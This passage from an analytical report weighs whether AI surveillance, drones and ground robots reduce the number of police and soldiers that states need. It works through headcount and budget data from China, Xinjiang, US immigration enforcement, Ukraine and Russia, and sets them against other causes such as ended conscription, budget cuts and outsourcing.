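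Ageing populations produce the same symptoms more slowly, and affect conscript armies most. Suppose a country calls up every fit man for 18 months, and the number reaching service age falls from 300,000 a year to 200,000. The number of conscripts then drops from 450,000 to 300,000. If longer lives keep the total population about the same, headcount per resident also falls by about a third. Headcount per person of service age would hardly change, because the state is still calling on the young as heavily as before. South Korea is the best-known country in roughly this position.

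Staff shortages are the hardest of the other causes to separate from a falling need for enforcers, because they give governments a reason to automate. An army that can't fill its guard posts may buy cameras and sentry robots for them, then abolish the posts. The ruler then needs fewer people, even though the change began with a shortage. The sign of this change is that the government stops trying to fill the posts.

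### Budget cuts

Budget cuts can look much like automation, as they did in the police of England and Wales. Home Office counts put the number of officers at about 144,000 in March 2010 and about 122,000 in March 2018, after several years of cuts to police budgets. Relative to population, that is a fall of about 20%, from roughly 258 officers per 100,000 people to 207, or 2.7% a year for eight years. Over the same years, British police forces bought body-worn cameras and a good deal of new software. A screen that compares each country with its own past would have flagged the fall in officers.

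But funding then rose again, and in 2019 the government promised 20,000 more officers. *England and Wales have fewer police officers than any major European nation* (Jacques 2022) cites a briefing by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, that put the rate at 228 officers per 100,000 people by March 2021. By March 2023 there were about 147,000 officers, more than in 2010, but the population had grown by 9% since then, so the rate was still only about 242.

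The recovery is strong evidence that machines had not taken over the officers' work, since a government with money to spend would otherwise have had little reason to hire them back. This test takes a decade, but two signs already pointed the same way in 2015. Total police spending was falling along with headcount, and forces were cutting civilian staff as well as officers. A force that automates usually has to spend money on systems and on the people who run them.

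Budget cuts can raise or lower the share of spending that goes to personnel. Governments often postpone purchases before they dismiss anyone, which raises the share at first. Later redundancies and pay freezes can bring it back down.

### Contractors and private security

Outsourcing lowers headcounts and personnel spending, but about as many people still do the work, on another employer's payroll. In a modest example from the French reform, the ministry redirected the money for 1,620 civilian posts to subcontractors, and its 2000 budget moved €45 million from pay to running costs for outsourcing.

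Private security does the same to police statistics in a less visible way. When shopping centres, housing estates and railway stations hire their own guards, the police may patrol them less, and no public budget records the change at all. The evidence that would settle the matter is outside both series, in contract registers and in the licensing records that many countries keep for private guards. If those numbers rise as police numbers fall, the state or the property owners have swapped one kind of enforcer for another. (A private guard usually has fewer powers than a police officer, so the exchange isn't exact.)

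### Changes in threat and crime

The United States cut its active-duty forces from about 2.1 million in 1989 to about 1.4 million a decade later. The end of the draft does not explain the cut, since that happened in 1973. The collapse of the Soviet Union had removed much of the reason for a large military. Procurement fell even faster than headcount, which distinguishes this cut from one in which machines replace people. A government that expects less fighting buys less equipment and also employs fewer people.

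A growing threat can instead enlarge a force while lowering the share of defence spending that goes to personnel. Lithuania had 8,600 service members in 2014 and 11,800 a year later, after it brought back conscription in response to Russia's annexation of Crimea. By 2025 it had 19,000, its defence spending had risen more than sixfold in real terms, and its personnel share had fallen from 58% to 25%. Lithuania had more than doubled its number of service members, although the fall in the share alone would suggest that it depended much less on people.

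The mix of crime also affects police headcounts, because some offences take far more work than others. Richard Hyde, who wrote the Social Market Foundation briefing, argues that the growth of fraud is making policing more labour-intensive. Jacques reports Hyde's estimate that England and Wales would need about 70,000 officers beyond the 20,000 already promised to reach the European average of 357 per 100,000. That average is a weak guide to what a country needs, especially given how differently countries count police. If crime shifts towards complex cases such as fraud, a force could automate a great deal and still grow, so its headcount would not show the automation. On the other hand, fraud investigation is largely searching records, which software can increasingly do, so the same trend may eventually reduce staffing. Checking for either effect requires figures for staff and cases by type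 of offence, not just totals.

### Why some armies rely more on machines

The causes above explain changes within one country. Political scientists have also studied why armies differ so much in size and reliance on equipment, and their answers suggest how much variation exists without AI.

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) assembled data on the size of armies in thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They conclude that transport and communication technology had the most influence on army size. Armies grew much larger in the nineteenth century because railways made it possible to move and feed them. They shrank in the late twentieth century, when weapons that deliver explosives accurately from a distance made mass armies less attractive. They find little sign that the French Revolution, often treated as the birth of the mass army, was a turning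 point in levels of mobilization.

Better machines do not always mean fewer soldiers. Technology raised headcounts in one century, when railways complemented soldiers, and lowered them in another, when guided missiles replaced some of them. The study covers great powers preparing to fight each other, not police or governments controlling their own populations. When a technology spreads to all the great powers within a few decades, its effect is also hard to separate from other changes in the same period, and the late twentieth century brought nuclear weapons and a long peace between the major powers.

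Erik Gartzke's 2001 article *Democracy and the Preparation for War* tested whether democracies prefer machines because voters dislike casualties. It compared how states with different political systems divide their military effort between capital and labour, and concluded that the relative abundance of capital and labour in a country's economy explained the division better than its type of government did. Rich countries where labour is expensive build machine-heavy forces, much as they build machine-heavy factories. This is the effect of the w/r ratio in the substitution formula, seen across countries. Economic growth alone should therefore push armies towards equipment over time.

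Caverley (2014), in *Analyses of arming and war*, built a new dataset with three measures of the ratio between a state's stock of military capital and its personnel. Caverley used it to study how democracies behave, and argues that capital-heavy forces, especially in combination with economic inequality, allow them to act more boldly to change the international status quo. The measure is useful here regardless of that argument. A stock of equipment adds up purchases over many years, so it doesn't change as abruptly as the personnel share of spending when a government buys a fleet of aircraft all at once.

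Sechser and Saunders (2010), in *The Army You Have*, studied why some armies were more mechanized than others between 1979 and 2001. The ratio of vehicles to soldiers measures equipment directly, rather than through spending. Armies already differed in mechanization before drones or military AI were common, so a high ratio of vehicles to soldiers is not by itself evidence of automation.

Four years later, Saunders and Sechser (2014), in *The new defense budget may change less than you think*, discussed a proposal to cut the American army's manpower. They wrote that the smaller army would still be ready for a conventional war but would be too small for long occupations or stabilization missions such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan. By then, machines had replaced people much more in destroying an enemy's forces than in controlling a population. A ruler worried about unrest at home has to control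 a population, and an army's equipment share is weak evidence about that task.

### Is professionalization really a separate cause?

One could argue that professionalization, treated so far as an alternative to machines replacing people, is an early stage of that replacement. If Onorato and colleagues are right, states gave up mass armies and conscription partly because of precision weapons. Whatever the cause, states that ended conscription now need the cooperation of fewer citizens.

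An older argument holds that rulers who need mass armies have to offer something in return. The economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni make this argument about the switch from mercenaries to conscripts that began in the late eighteenth century, in a working paper whose abstract is reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). When France ended conscription, it replaced about 201,000 conscripts with about 72,000 additional volunteers. If the argument is right, a government that no longer drafts people's sons has one less reason to consider what those families want.

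The French figures also show that this explanation is incomplete. National service had already become narrow, and *L'ambition sociale de l'armée française* (2005), published by the French military's research institute, IRSEM, mentions the common objection that by its last years it reached barely a quarter of each age group. The number of volunteers grew by 17%. The ministry had to raise the pay of the lowest ranks by almost two thirds, and it still struggled to fill its posts. Volunteers have an everyday bargaining power that conscripts lack, because they can take another job, while conscripts face prison if they refuse to turn up. The gendarmerie, the part of the forces that polices French citizens, also grew, from 93,669 posts to 98,134.

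The reply is therefore about half right. Professionalization narrowed the part of society whose consent the French state needed for its defence, and strengthened the position of those who remained. AI automation would probably narrow that group too, but it would eventually weaken the position of those who remained, since a ruler who can replace volunteers does not need to outbid civilian employers for them. Pay distinguishes the two. Falling headcount with rising relative pay suggests professionalization. If both fell for years while the force still did its work and there was no sign of austerity, that would be hard to explain without automation.

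So analysts shouldn't remove the end of conscription from a series as if it were an error. It was a real change in dependence, with a known date, and the years after it need a new baseline. The change can also be reversed, as it was when Lithuania brought back conscription in 2015 and Sweden did so soon afterwards.

The table gives the usual direction of each cause, with substitution at the end for comparison.

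| Cause | Headcount | Personnel share |
|---|---|---|
| End of conscription, flat budget (France) | Down | Up |
| Troop cuts, fast-growing budget (China) | Down | Down |
| Rearmament | Level or up | Down |
| Higher pay or pensions | Level; down if the budget is fixed | Up |
| Recruitment shortage | Down | Down if posts stay vacant, up if pay rises to fill them |
| Ageing population, conscript army | Down | Little change at first, then up with pensions |
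| Budget cuts | Down | Often up at first, then either way |
| Outsourcing | Down | Down |
| Reduced threat | Down | Up if purchases fall faster than headcount |
| Increased threat | Up | Usually down |
| More labour-intensive crime | Up | Usually up |
| Substitution, machines replace people easily | Down, unless the ruler buys much more coercion | Down |
| Substitution, machines replace people with difficulty | Down if the ruler wants the same result | Up |

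## Police staffing where AI surveillance has been bought

Most of the causes in that table affect a whole country at once, so comparing places within one country can rule many of them out. China suits this comparison because local police forces buy their own surveillance systems, the government publishes the contracts, and some places have bought far more than others. One study of those contracts found that police hiring fell slightly after a purchase. But police numbers rose sharply in Xinjiang, the region best known for mass surveillance.

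### Hiring after a purchase

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched about 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 firms that make facial recognition software, which yielded 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. They then compared prefectures (the level of government between province and county) using these contracts and 9,267 episodes of local unrest that the GDELT project had extracted from news reports.

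The study first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Because restless places may differ from quiet ones in other ways, the study also used weather to isolate the effect of unrest. Thunder or heavy rain affects whether people protest on a given day, but gives a police department no obvious reason to buy software. Using only the unrest that weather predicted gave a larger estimate, just under 0.4 standard deviations.

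They then tested whether the systems worked. Weather that usually accompanies unrest was followed by less of it in prefectures that had already bought more police AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools.

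Beraja and colleagues report their staffing result in the online appendix. They collected police job listings for 2013 to 2019 from OffCN, a company that specializes in public-sector recruitment, and sorted them into street jobs and desk jobs. A prefecture with one standard deviation more AI contracts hired 0.072 standard deviations fewer police a year later. The standard error is 0.039, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.148 to +0.004 and just includes zero. There is stronger evidence that hiring shifted toward desk jobs, whose share of new hires rose by 4.4 to 4.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points.

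The average department in the data hired 32 people a year, 14 of them for desk jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation of hiring is also 32. Then a one-standard-deviation increase in AI means about 2.3 fewer hires a year, a fall of 7%. If the desk share also rises from 44% to 48%, the department still hires about 14 people for desk jobs, but street hires fall from 18 to about 15, which accounts for the whole reduction.

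Beraja and colleagues interpret the result as AI replacing patrol officers and complementing the desk staff who analyse what the software finds. Their study is the only evidence here that covers both parts of the pattern described at the start, since the prefectures that bought AI hired somewhat fewer police and also became better at suppressing unrest.

### How much weight the hiring result can carry

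The hiring result is the weakest of the study's main findings on political control because the weather test doesn't apply to it, which leaves only a correlation between purchases and later hiring. Beraja and colleagues control for local government revenue and population, but a department that spends heavily on software may have less money left for recruits, and a department that struggles to recruit may buy software to cope. In either case, hiring would fall after a purchase even if the software did none of the officers' work.

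The standard errors may also be too small. Elsewhere in the study they account for similarity among observations from the same prefecture, but in the hiring table they do not. A borderline result might not remain significant after that correction.

The listings probably cover only part of police recruitment. If the 344 prefectures average 32 hires a year each, the total is about 11,000. A national force of 2 million that lost 3% of its officers a year would need 60,000 recruits a year to stay the same size. It is also unclear from the appendix whether the listings include auxiliary police, whom local forces hire on contract and who accounted for most of the police growth in Xinjiang.

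A drop in hiring changes total staff only slightly. If a department has 1,000 officers and loses 30 a year, it grows slightly with 32 hires and stays about level with 2.3 fewer. The difference is 0.23% of the force a year, or a little over 2% after ten years. The 2010 audit of UN police data found that police numbers fell by 3% a year or more in one place in seven without any AI, so an effect this small would not be noticeable in a national headcount. Hiring is a more sensitive measure because governments seldom dismiss police officers, and a force that needs fewer people usually starts by replacing fewer of those who leave.

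The study has no data on police budgets, so it can't show how the personnel share of spending changed. Spending on software and cameras rose and hiring fell, and both would lower the share. But Beraja and colleagues describe the desk jobs as higher-skilled, and if these jobs also pay more, the higher pay would offset some of the fall.

The change in the mix of jobs contradicts the theory described earlier, which suggested that jobs watching screens might be cut first and jobs patrolling and arresting might be cut last. The systems of the 2010s created desk work because somebody had to check the matches they produced. Newer systems can do much of that checking.

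### Pei and Weber on how much labour Chinese control needs

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China's Communist Party depends much less on surveillance technology than most reporting suggests. The book draws mainly on local yearbooks, police gazetteers and police textbooks. In a 2024 essay, Pei estimates that China's domestic political police have only 60,000 to 100,000 officers, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one full-time employee for every 165 people, and the Soviet KGB had one for every 595. Pei's estimate rests on a few local figures, such as those for the city of Puyang, where 40 officers, 2.4% of the local force, did this work in 1993.

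So few officers are enough because ordinary police stations do the routine surveillance and many people outside the police help them. Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, that there may be up to 15 million active informers. The party can recruit them because it controls jobs and opportunities and can punish people who refuse. Local governments also divide towns into grids of about 1,000 residents, each with a paid attendant who patrols and reports problems through a phone app. One attendant per grid across the whole country would require about 1.4 million attendants.

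The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), a piece on the book, gives China about 2 million uniformed police, or roughly 143 per 100,000 people. That is less than half the median of 303 in the 2010 audit. Pei's explanation, that the party gets much of the work done by people who are not on the police payroll, accounts for the low rate better than automated policing does. Fifteen million informers would come to about 1,070 per 100,000, about seven times the police rate.

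Pei also disputes that the technology saves money. Cameras need cleaning, and the systems need constant maintenance and upgrades. Local governments pay for about 85% of domestic security, many of them are short of funds, and Pei expects them to cut technology first. The technology is also easy to evade, since a mask or hat can defeat facial recognition and aluminium foil can hide a phone, whereas nobody can be sure which colleague is an informer. But Pei does think that phone tracking makes the Chinese system more powerful than the Stasi was, and argues that machines complement informers.

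Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, accepts that much of this describes the past decade but argues that it is becoming out of date. Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, counts 700 million surveillance cameras in China, one for every two people. Police officers used to read the data from such systems and direct units in response, and Weber argues that large language models are taking over that work. In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced a city management system in which one AI agent coordinates others and can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Yichang and Wuyishan were the first two cities to adopt it, and people there still set the goals and approve crucial decisions. The same month, police in the Binjiang district of Hangzhou introduced a humanoid patrol robot that works with drones, four-legged robots and driverless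 vehicles.

Weber concedes that machines cannot yet do the work Pei considers most important. Robots may identify suspicious behaviour and guide people, but they cannot make arrests and do not visit dissidents at home to check on them. Chinese police describe the rule for AI as "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Weber's most striking example is a hypothetical in which an AI agent identifies everyone at a protest, restricts their travel and assigns them to re-education.

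Pei's and Weber's accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because Pei's evidence comes mostly from the 1990s to the 2010s and Weber's from product launches and pilot projects in 2025. Both treat physical enforcement as the bottleneck, and the question is whether it will remain one. Weber gives no staffing figures for Hangzhou, Yichang or Wuyishan, so the article shows that police are starting to use machines but not that anyone has lost a job to them.

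Pei and Weber differ more sharply over rival agencies. According to Weber, Pei argues that the system uses so much labour partly because the party does not want to depend on any single security service. At least two services do domestic political spying, and each gives the leadership a check on what the other reports. This duplication has little to do with how many people the state needs to watch the public. Weber answers that camera data can now reach senior officials without passing through local bureaucrats who might edit it. If leaders came to trust that data, they could shrink agencies that exist partly to check on each other, even if arrests still required people.

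If software replaced a million informers, the police headcount rate would not change, because it doesn't include informers. The personnel share would hardly change either, because many informers are unpaid.

Answering questions about the book in China Leadership Monitor, Pei gives a reason not to generalize from China. He says other governments can import the cameras and software but not the Communist Party, and without its hold over people's lives they probably could not recruit and keep so many volunteer informers. A government that bought the same equipment might have to hire more police to act on the information it collected.

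### Xinjiang

The Chinese government greatly increased police recruitment in Xinjiang as it built its most intensive surveillance system there. It has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in this north-western region. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, the 2026 study cited earlier, argues that AI dramatically reduces the labour that surveillance needs, yet one of its six cases is Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform.

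Zenz (2018) counted public job adverts in Xinjiang for *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs*, testimony to the US Congress that draws on work with James Leibold. In the 12 months after Chen Quanguo became the region's party secretary in August 2016, Xinjiang advertised 100,680 security jobs, about 13 times the yearly average for 2009 to 2015. It had advertised only 64,505 in the decade before. Of the new police jobs, 86% were for assistant police. Most of these were for "convenience police stations", small posts every 300 to 500 metres in dense urban centres.

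Xinjiang's fixed investment in information technology and communications rose at the same time, from 5.1 billion yuan in 2013 to 10.1 billion in 2014 and 13.6 billion in 2016. This category includes much besides policing. By 2016 Urumqi, the regional capital, had more than 160,000 security cameras, and 1,000 staff watched them around the clock. An estimated 86,000 people worked in the city's grid management system.

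Zenz estimates that by 2017 Xinjiang had about 113,000 police, or 478 per 100,000 people, compared with 212 for China as a whole. The estimate assumes that the authorities filled 75% of the advertised jobs and that 3% of police left each year. The national figure looks slightly too high, because it is based on 2.6 million police, which would be about 190 per 100,000. A lower figure would widen the gap with Xinjiang.

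Surveillance created work that only people could do. The police needed staff to check identity cards, scan phones, patrol and run checkpoints, and all of these tasks fed data into the system. The platform then produced lists of people to investigate. According to a leaked official bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training. Police had to find, question and detain those people. This matches the stage before full automation in Growiec's model, when better machines in one part of a job make people in the other part more valuable.

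The government may have hired some of the new staff partly to keep them loyal. Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, found that the assistant police jobs paid well for people with little education and so attracted many members of ethnic minorities. They describe hiring Uyghurs as itself a way to maintain stability, because it gave them an income and a stake in policing their own communities. A government that hires partly for this reason will have more police than its police work requires, and might keep them after machines could do that work.

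Xinjiang does not refute the hiring result in *AI-tocracy*. The study compares prefectures within national trends, and in 2016 and 2017 Xinjiang was in the middle of a campaign that its government would probably have staffed heavily with or without cameras. Ordinary prefectures bought software to keep order roughly as before, while Xinjiang's leaders wanted far more control than ever before. A large enough increase in demand for control raises police headcount even if each machine saves some labour.

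### Auxiliary police and security budgets

China's official police count leaves out auxiliaries, the category of police staff that grew most in Xinjiang. China Change's *China’s Ministry of Public Security Issues a Three-Year Action Plan* (2023) puts the regular force at 2 million, all of them civil servants. Local police bureaus hire auxiliaries on contract. Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang’s Rapidly Evolving Security State* explains that auxiliaries usually earn less, face lower entry requirements and in theory have no power to enforce the law. The official count would fall if a force replaced regular officers with auxiliaries, but it would not change if new software led a force to dismiss thousands of auxiliaries.

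Auxiliaries do more than office work. China Daily's *China records 12.8 percent drop in criminal cases in 2025* (2026) reports that 210 police officers and 142 auxiliaries died in the line of duty in 2025, so auxiliaries made up 40% of the deaths. In Guangdong, the police also draw on registered volunteers. ChinaFile's *The Police’s Strength Is Limited, but the People’s Strength Is Boundless* cites a late-2022 claim by the province's public security department that 670,000 residents belonged to safety associations, more than three times the number of regular police.

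China's central government also did not plan for fewer police posts as it expanded surveillance. China Change describes a 2023 plan, modeled on Xinjiang, to put a police station in every village or urban grid.

China's budgets do not separate police spending on people from spending on machines, but they allow a rough comparison of total spending with headcount. Official internal security spending rose from 711 billion yuan in 2012 to 1.44 trillion in 2022, staying at about 5.5% of all government spending. Within that, spending by the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, rose from 361 billion to 833 billion yuan. The regular force was about 2 million in both years, so ministry spending per officer rose about 2.3-fold, from roughly 180,000 yuan to 416,000.

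Wage growth could account for what looks like a large shift towards equipment. Average pay in China's urban non-private sector rose about 2.4 times over the same years, from roughly 47,000 yuan to 114,000. If police pay kept up, it alone would explain the rise, and the personnel share would have stayed about the same. This estimate is crude because the ministry's budget also grew when it took over border and guard units from the People's Armed Police around 2018, and nobody outside the government knows how the number of auxiliaries changed. The figure of "about 2 million", unchanged for a decade, may also be a round number that officials have not updated. Still, these totals give no sign that equipment crowded out staff.

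Xinjiang's domestic security spending grew much faster. The Jamestown Foundation found that it rose nearly tenfold within a decade, from 5.45 billion yuan in 2007. A budget that grows this fast can pay for both cameras and recruits.

### Camera upgrades and patrol robots since 2025

The newest systems could eliminate the desk jobs that facial recognition created. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which summarizes 2026 reporting by the *Financial Times*, describes local authorities adding language models to millions of old cameras. An officer can type a description, such as a woman in a red hat, and the system finds the footage. A manager at the camera maker Hikvision told the newspaper that police no longer need to review recordings by hand. The cameras can also raise an alert when a crowd forms or somebody drives erratically.

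Urumqi's camera staff give an idea of how much labour AI surveillance could save. In 2016 the city had 1,000 people watching screens, each responsible for about 160 cameras, or 480 if they worked in three shifts. If new software let one person do the work of five, the city could release 800 of them. That is less than 1% of the 86,000 people in the city's grid system, so the cut would be much easier to see in a count of video surveillance staff than in a total headcount.

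The upgrades are also cheap. According to The Decoder, one tender in Sichuan was for only about 175 cameras, and some agencies keep their old cameras and replace the servers with computers that process video locally, which also lowers their cloud bills. A police force could therefore become much more capable while its equipment spending stayed flat or fell, and the share of its budget spent on personnel might even rise.

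Other projects still depend on people. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, reviewed patents for AI that predicts unrest. Many of them use reports that grid attendants upload from their phones. A method from the Fujian Police Academy combines sound sensors, cameras and official reports to warn police of a gathering before it grows. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a security system in which AI and people work together. The patents don't show that the patented systems are in use, but the designs would make grid attendants' reports more useful and so give local governments a reason to keep the attendants.

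Evidence on the patrol robots is even more limited. Weber describes what the Hangzhou robots can do but doesn't report how many officers patrolled the district before and after they arrived. A fall in patrol numbers would not necessarily mean that robots had replaced officers, because China's police recorded 12.8% fewer criminal cases in 2025 than in 2024, and a force with less crime to deal with might cut patrols anyway.

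### Immigration enforcement in the United States

The United States has recently expanded both staff and surveillance for immigration enforcement. A July 2025 budget law gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people inside the country, about $75 billion to spend over several years. About $45 billion was for detention and about $30 billion for enforcement, including recruitment, bonuses, vehicles and information technology. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that ICE had hired 12,000 officers and agents in less than a year, raising the total from 10,000 to 22,000.

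The agency was buying AI while it recruited. In April 2025 it gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. The same budget law gave the border agency, Customs and Border Protection, about $4.1 billion to hire and train staff and $6.2 billion for technology. The law allowed the technology money to pay for surveillance towers only if they use AI to spot things that staff would otherwise have to identify.

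The reason is probably similar to the one in Xinjiang. Faster searching made each officer more useful, and the government wanted many more arrests. In May 2025 the White House adviser Stephen Miller set ICE a goal of 3,000 arrests a day, far above its earlier rate. Software can produce names and addresses quickly, but officers have to make the arrests and guards have to hold the detainees.

The personnel share of ICE's budget would be a poor guide to this expansion. If an officer costs $150,000 a year, the 12,000 recruits cost $1.8 billion annually, 60 times the whole Palantir contract, so the software would barely affect the budget. Detention could even make the agency look less dependent on people, because private companies run most of ICE's detention space. The government records payments to them as purchased services, although much of the money goes to guards' wages.

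A national headcount would also hide most of the change. The United States has roughly 800,000 state and local police officers, so 12,000 recruits add about 1.5% to the total, even though they more than doubled one agency's force.

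## Army size where drones and autonomous weapons are in use

Ukraine and Russia use unmanned weapons more than any other countries, and both have far more soldiers than they did before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The war is mainly useful for showing which jobs machines take over while an army grows. Among countries at peace, South Korea is the clearest case of an announced troop cut that officials link to AI, on top of a much larger decline caused by its low birth rate.

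### Ukraine's soldiers and drones

Ukraine had roughly 200,000 active service members before the invasion. Its president put the number at 700,000 in May 2022 and 880,000 in January 2025. The official figure is now about 1 million, according to ABC News' *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026), an Associated Press report. These totals may not all cover the same services. Based on an estimated population of 39 million, the latest total is about 2,560 service members per 100,000 people, roughly five times the pre-war rate.

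Drone output grew much faster. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre, reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. In 2025 more than 500 companies made 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching the camera feed in goggles. Most FPV drones carry explosives and are destroyed on impact, like shells, so output figures are a poor guide to how many people they have replaced.

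Molloy attributes about 80% of Russian battlefield casualties to Ukrainian drones. Yet some Ukrainian units are at half strength, and ABC News reports that the army has too few troops to exploit the advantage its drones create. A deputy commander near Pokrovsk said that his battalion could barely hold its sector, let alone advance. In June 2026 the defence ministry introduced higher pay and fixed terms of service for infantry. The higher pay fits Growiec's model of partial automation, which predicts higher pay for the jobs that machines do worst.

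### How many people a drone needs

About 80,000 people take part in Ukrainian drone operations, according to an armed forces count reported in Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* Pilots and commanders told the newspaper that 25,000 to 40,000 of them fly drones in combat, or about one pilot for every two to three people involved. The Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch created in June 2024, have about 15,000 members and advertise roughly two non-flying jobs for each pilot job.

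In December 2025, the Kyiv Independent watched a first-person-view (FPV) drone team at work near Kupiansk. One man armed the drone, another flew it and a third located the Russian soldiers it was to attack. RSI Europe, a drone manufacturer, also includes a relay pilot in the team when a second drone has to carry the signal, and a driver when the team moves around. It warns that smaller teams work more slowly and make more mistakes, and as a manufacturer it has little reason to exaggerate how many people its product needs.

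Larger drones can need far more people. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the figure for older models at up to 150–200 people per aircraft, including maintenance, piloting and targeting crews.

The first big gain from AI was a cut in the number of drones needed per target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit could destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. A crew of three that launches ten drones a day would hit six or seven targets instead of one, although each drone would still need the same crew. The force would use both fewer drones and fewer hours of work per target, so personnel's share of spending might hardly change.

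Autonomy also shortened training. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. But experts interviewed for *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) attributed up to 80% of a mission's success to the pilot's skill.

Some units have begun to use fewer pilots per drone. Heavy bomber drones can spend more than 25 minutes flying each way, and software can fly them for that time. According to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group now assigns up to five bombers to one pilot, who takes control for a few minutes to line up each strike.

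The saving for the whole crew is smaller than the saving in pilots. If each bomber otherwise needed a pilot and two other people, a raid by five bombers would take 15 people. With one pilot for all five, it would take 11, a saving of 27%, although four of the five pilots would no longer be needed. Larger savings would require machines that load munitions and repair aircraft. Euromaidan Press reports that Yevhen Lesin of the 412th Nemesis brigade, another Ukrainian drone unit, warned that launching drones automatically from ground robots increases the number of people needed.

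Lasar's Group is still unusual. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, writes that each additional drone generally needs another operator, and cites one robotics executive's estimate that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Desk work has changed faster, with CSIS finding that AI had replaced 99% of the human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text. This fits the earlier expectation that analysts would lose their jobs before people in the field.

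### Ground robots

Ground robots now carry ammunition, food and water over the last few kilometres to the front and bring the wounded back, a dangerous job that soldiers used to do on foot. Ukrainian units ran 7,511 of these missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). The defence ministry's figure for October was 31,398, about 1,000 a day (Ганжа, *Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів*, 2026).

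Small Wars Journal puts the robots' share of front-line logistics at roughly 80%. That may be true of the best-equipped units, and Bidochko reports that robots make up to 90% of deliveries in one regiment. But 80% seems too high for the whole front, because the 230 units using ground robots in May ran 14,059 missions, about two per unit per day.

Even if robots took over all of this work, the army's headcount would barely change. If each of the 1,000 daily missions saved four soldiers a full day's work, the robots would do the work of 4,000 people, or 0.4% of the force, and the army would need some of those people to operate and repair the robots.

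The robots may even increase headcount by keeping soldiers alive. The Ukrainian General Staff estimated in a 2024 model, cited by Bidochko, that systematic use of ground robots could cut personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30%. At 30%, a unit of 1,000 that would otherwise lose 200 people a year would lose 140, so it would end the year with 60 more soldiers or need 60 fewer recruits.

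Robots that fight are much rarer. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots, combat makes up 2% of the robots' tasks. CSIS describes Ukraine's first fully unmanned attack, near Lyptsi in December 2024, in which dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones destroyed Russian positions without any infantry. People steered all of them remotely. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains why support tasks suit robots better than infantry work. Finding a way across a battlefield takes a lot of computing, and the robot must either carry the computer, which is expensive, or rely on a radio link that the enemy can attack.

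In November 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines without soldiers, and Russian drones stopped them. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) expects the setback to matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

From Ukraine's headcount rate alone, an analyst would correctly conclude that the state had come to need many more people. In March 2026 the then defence minister said that about 2 million men were evading service and about 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission. Neither number would much worry a government that could rely on machines instead of soldiers. But the headcount rate does not show that robots were taking over supply work.

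The published personnel share would be too high, because donors have supplied many of Ukraine's weapons and those weapons do not appear in its budget.

### Russia's authorized strength

Russia sets the size of its armed forces by presidential decree, so the legal limit is public even though the actual number of troops is not:

| Date the limit took effect | Authorized service members |
|---|---|
| Before the invasion | 1,013,628 |
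| January 2023 | 1,150,628 |
| December 2023 | 1,320,000 |
| December 2024 | 1,500,000 |
| March 2026 | 1,502,640 |
| June 2026 | 1,510,000 |
| July 2026 | 1,535,000 |
| September 2026 | 1,550,500 |

Meduza's *Putin orders fourth expansion of Russia’s armed forces this year* (2026) reports that Putin raised the limit on the size of the armed forces four times in seven months, one more time than in the previous four years. The 2026 increases were small, however, adding 50,500 service members in total. Half of those were for new military construction units, according to *Путин увеличил штатную численность российской армии* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости.

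The limit on the size of Russia's army doesn't show how many soldiers Russia has to replace. Russian officials reported about 450,000 new military contracts in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. If recruitment continued at that pace in 2026, most recruits replaced soldiers who had died, been wounded or left, because the authorized force grew by only about 50,000. Recruitment is also expensive. In 2024 Russia roughly doubled the federal signing bonus to 400,000 roubles, and regional governments add their own bonuses.

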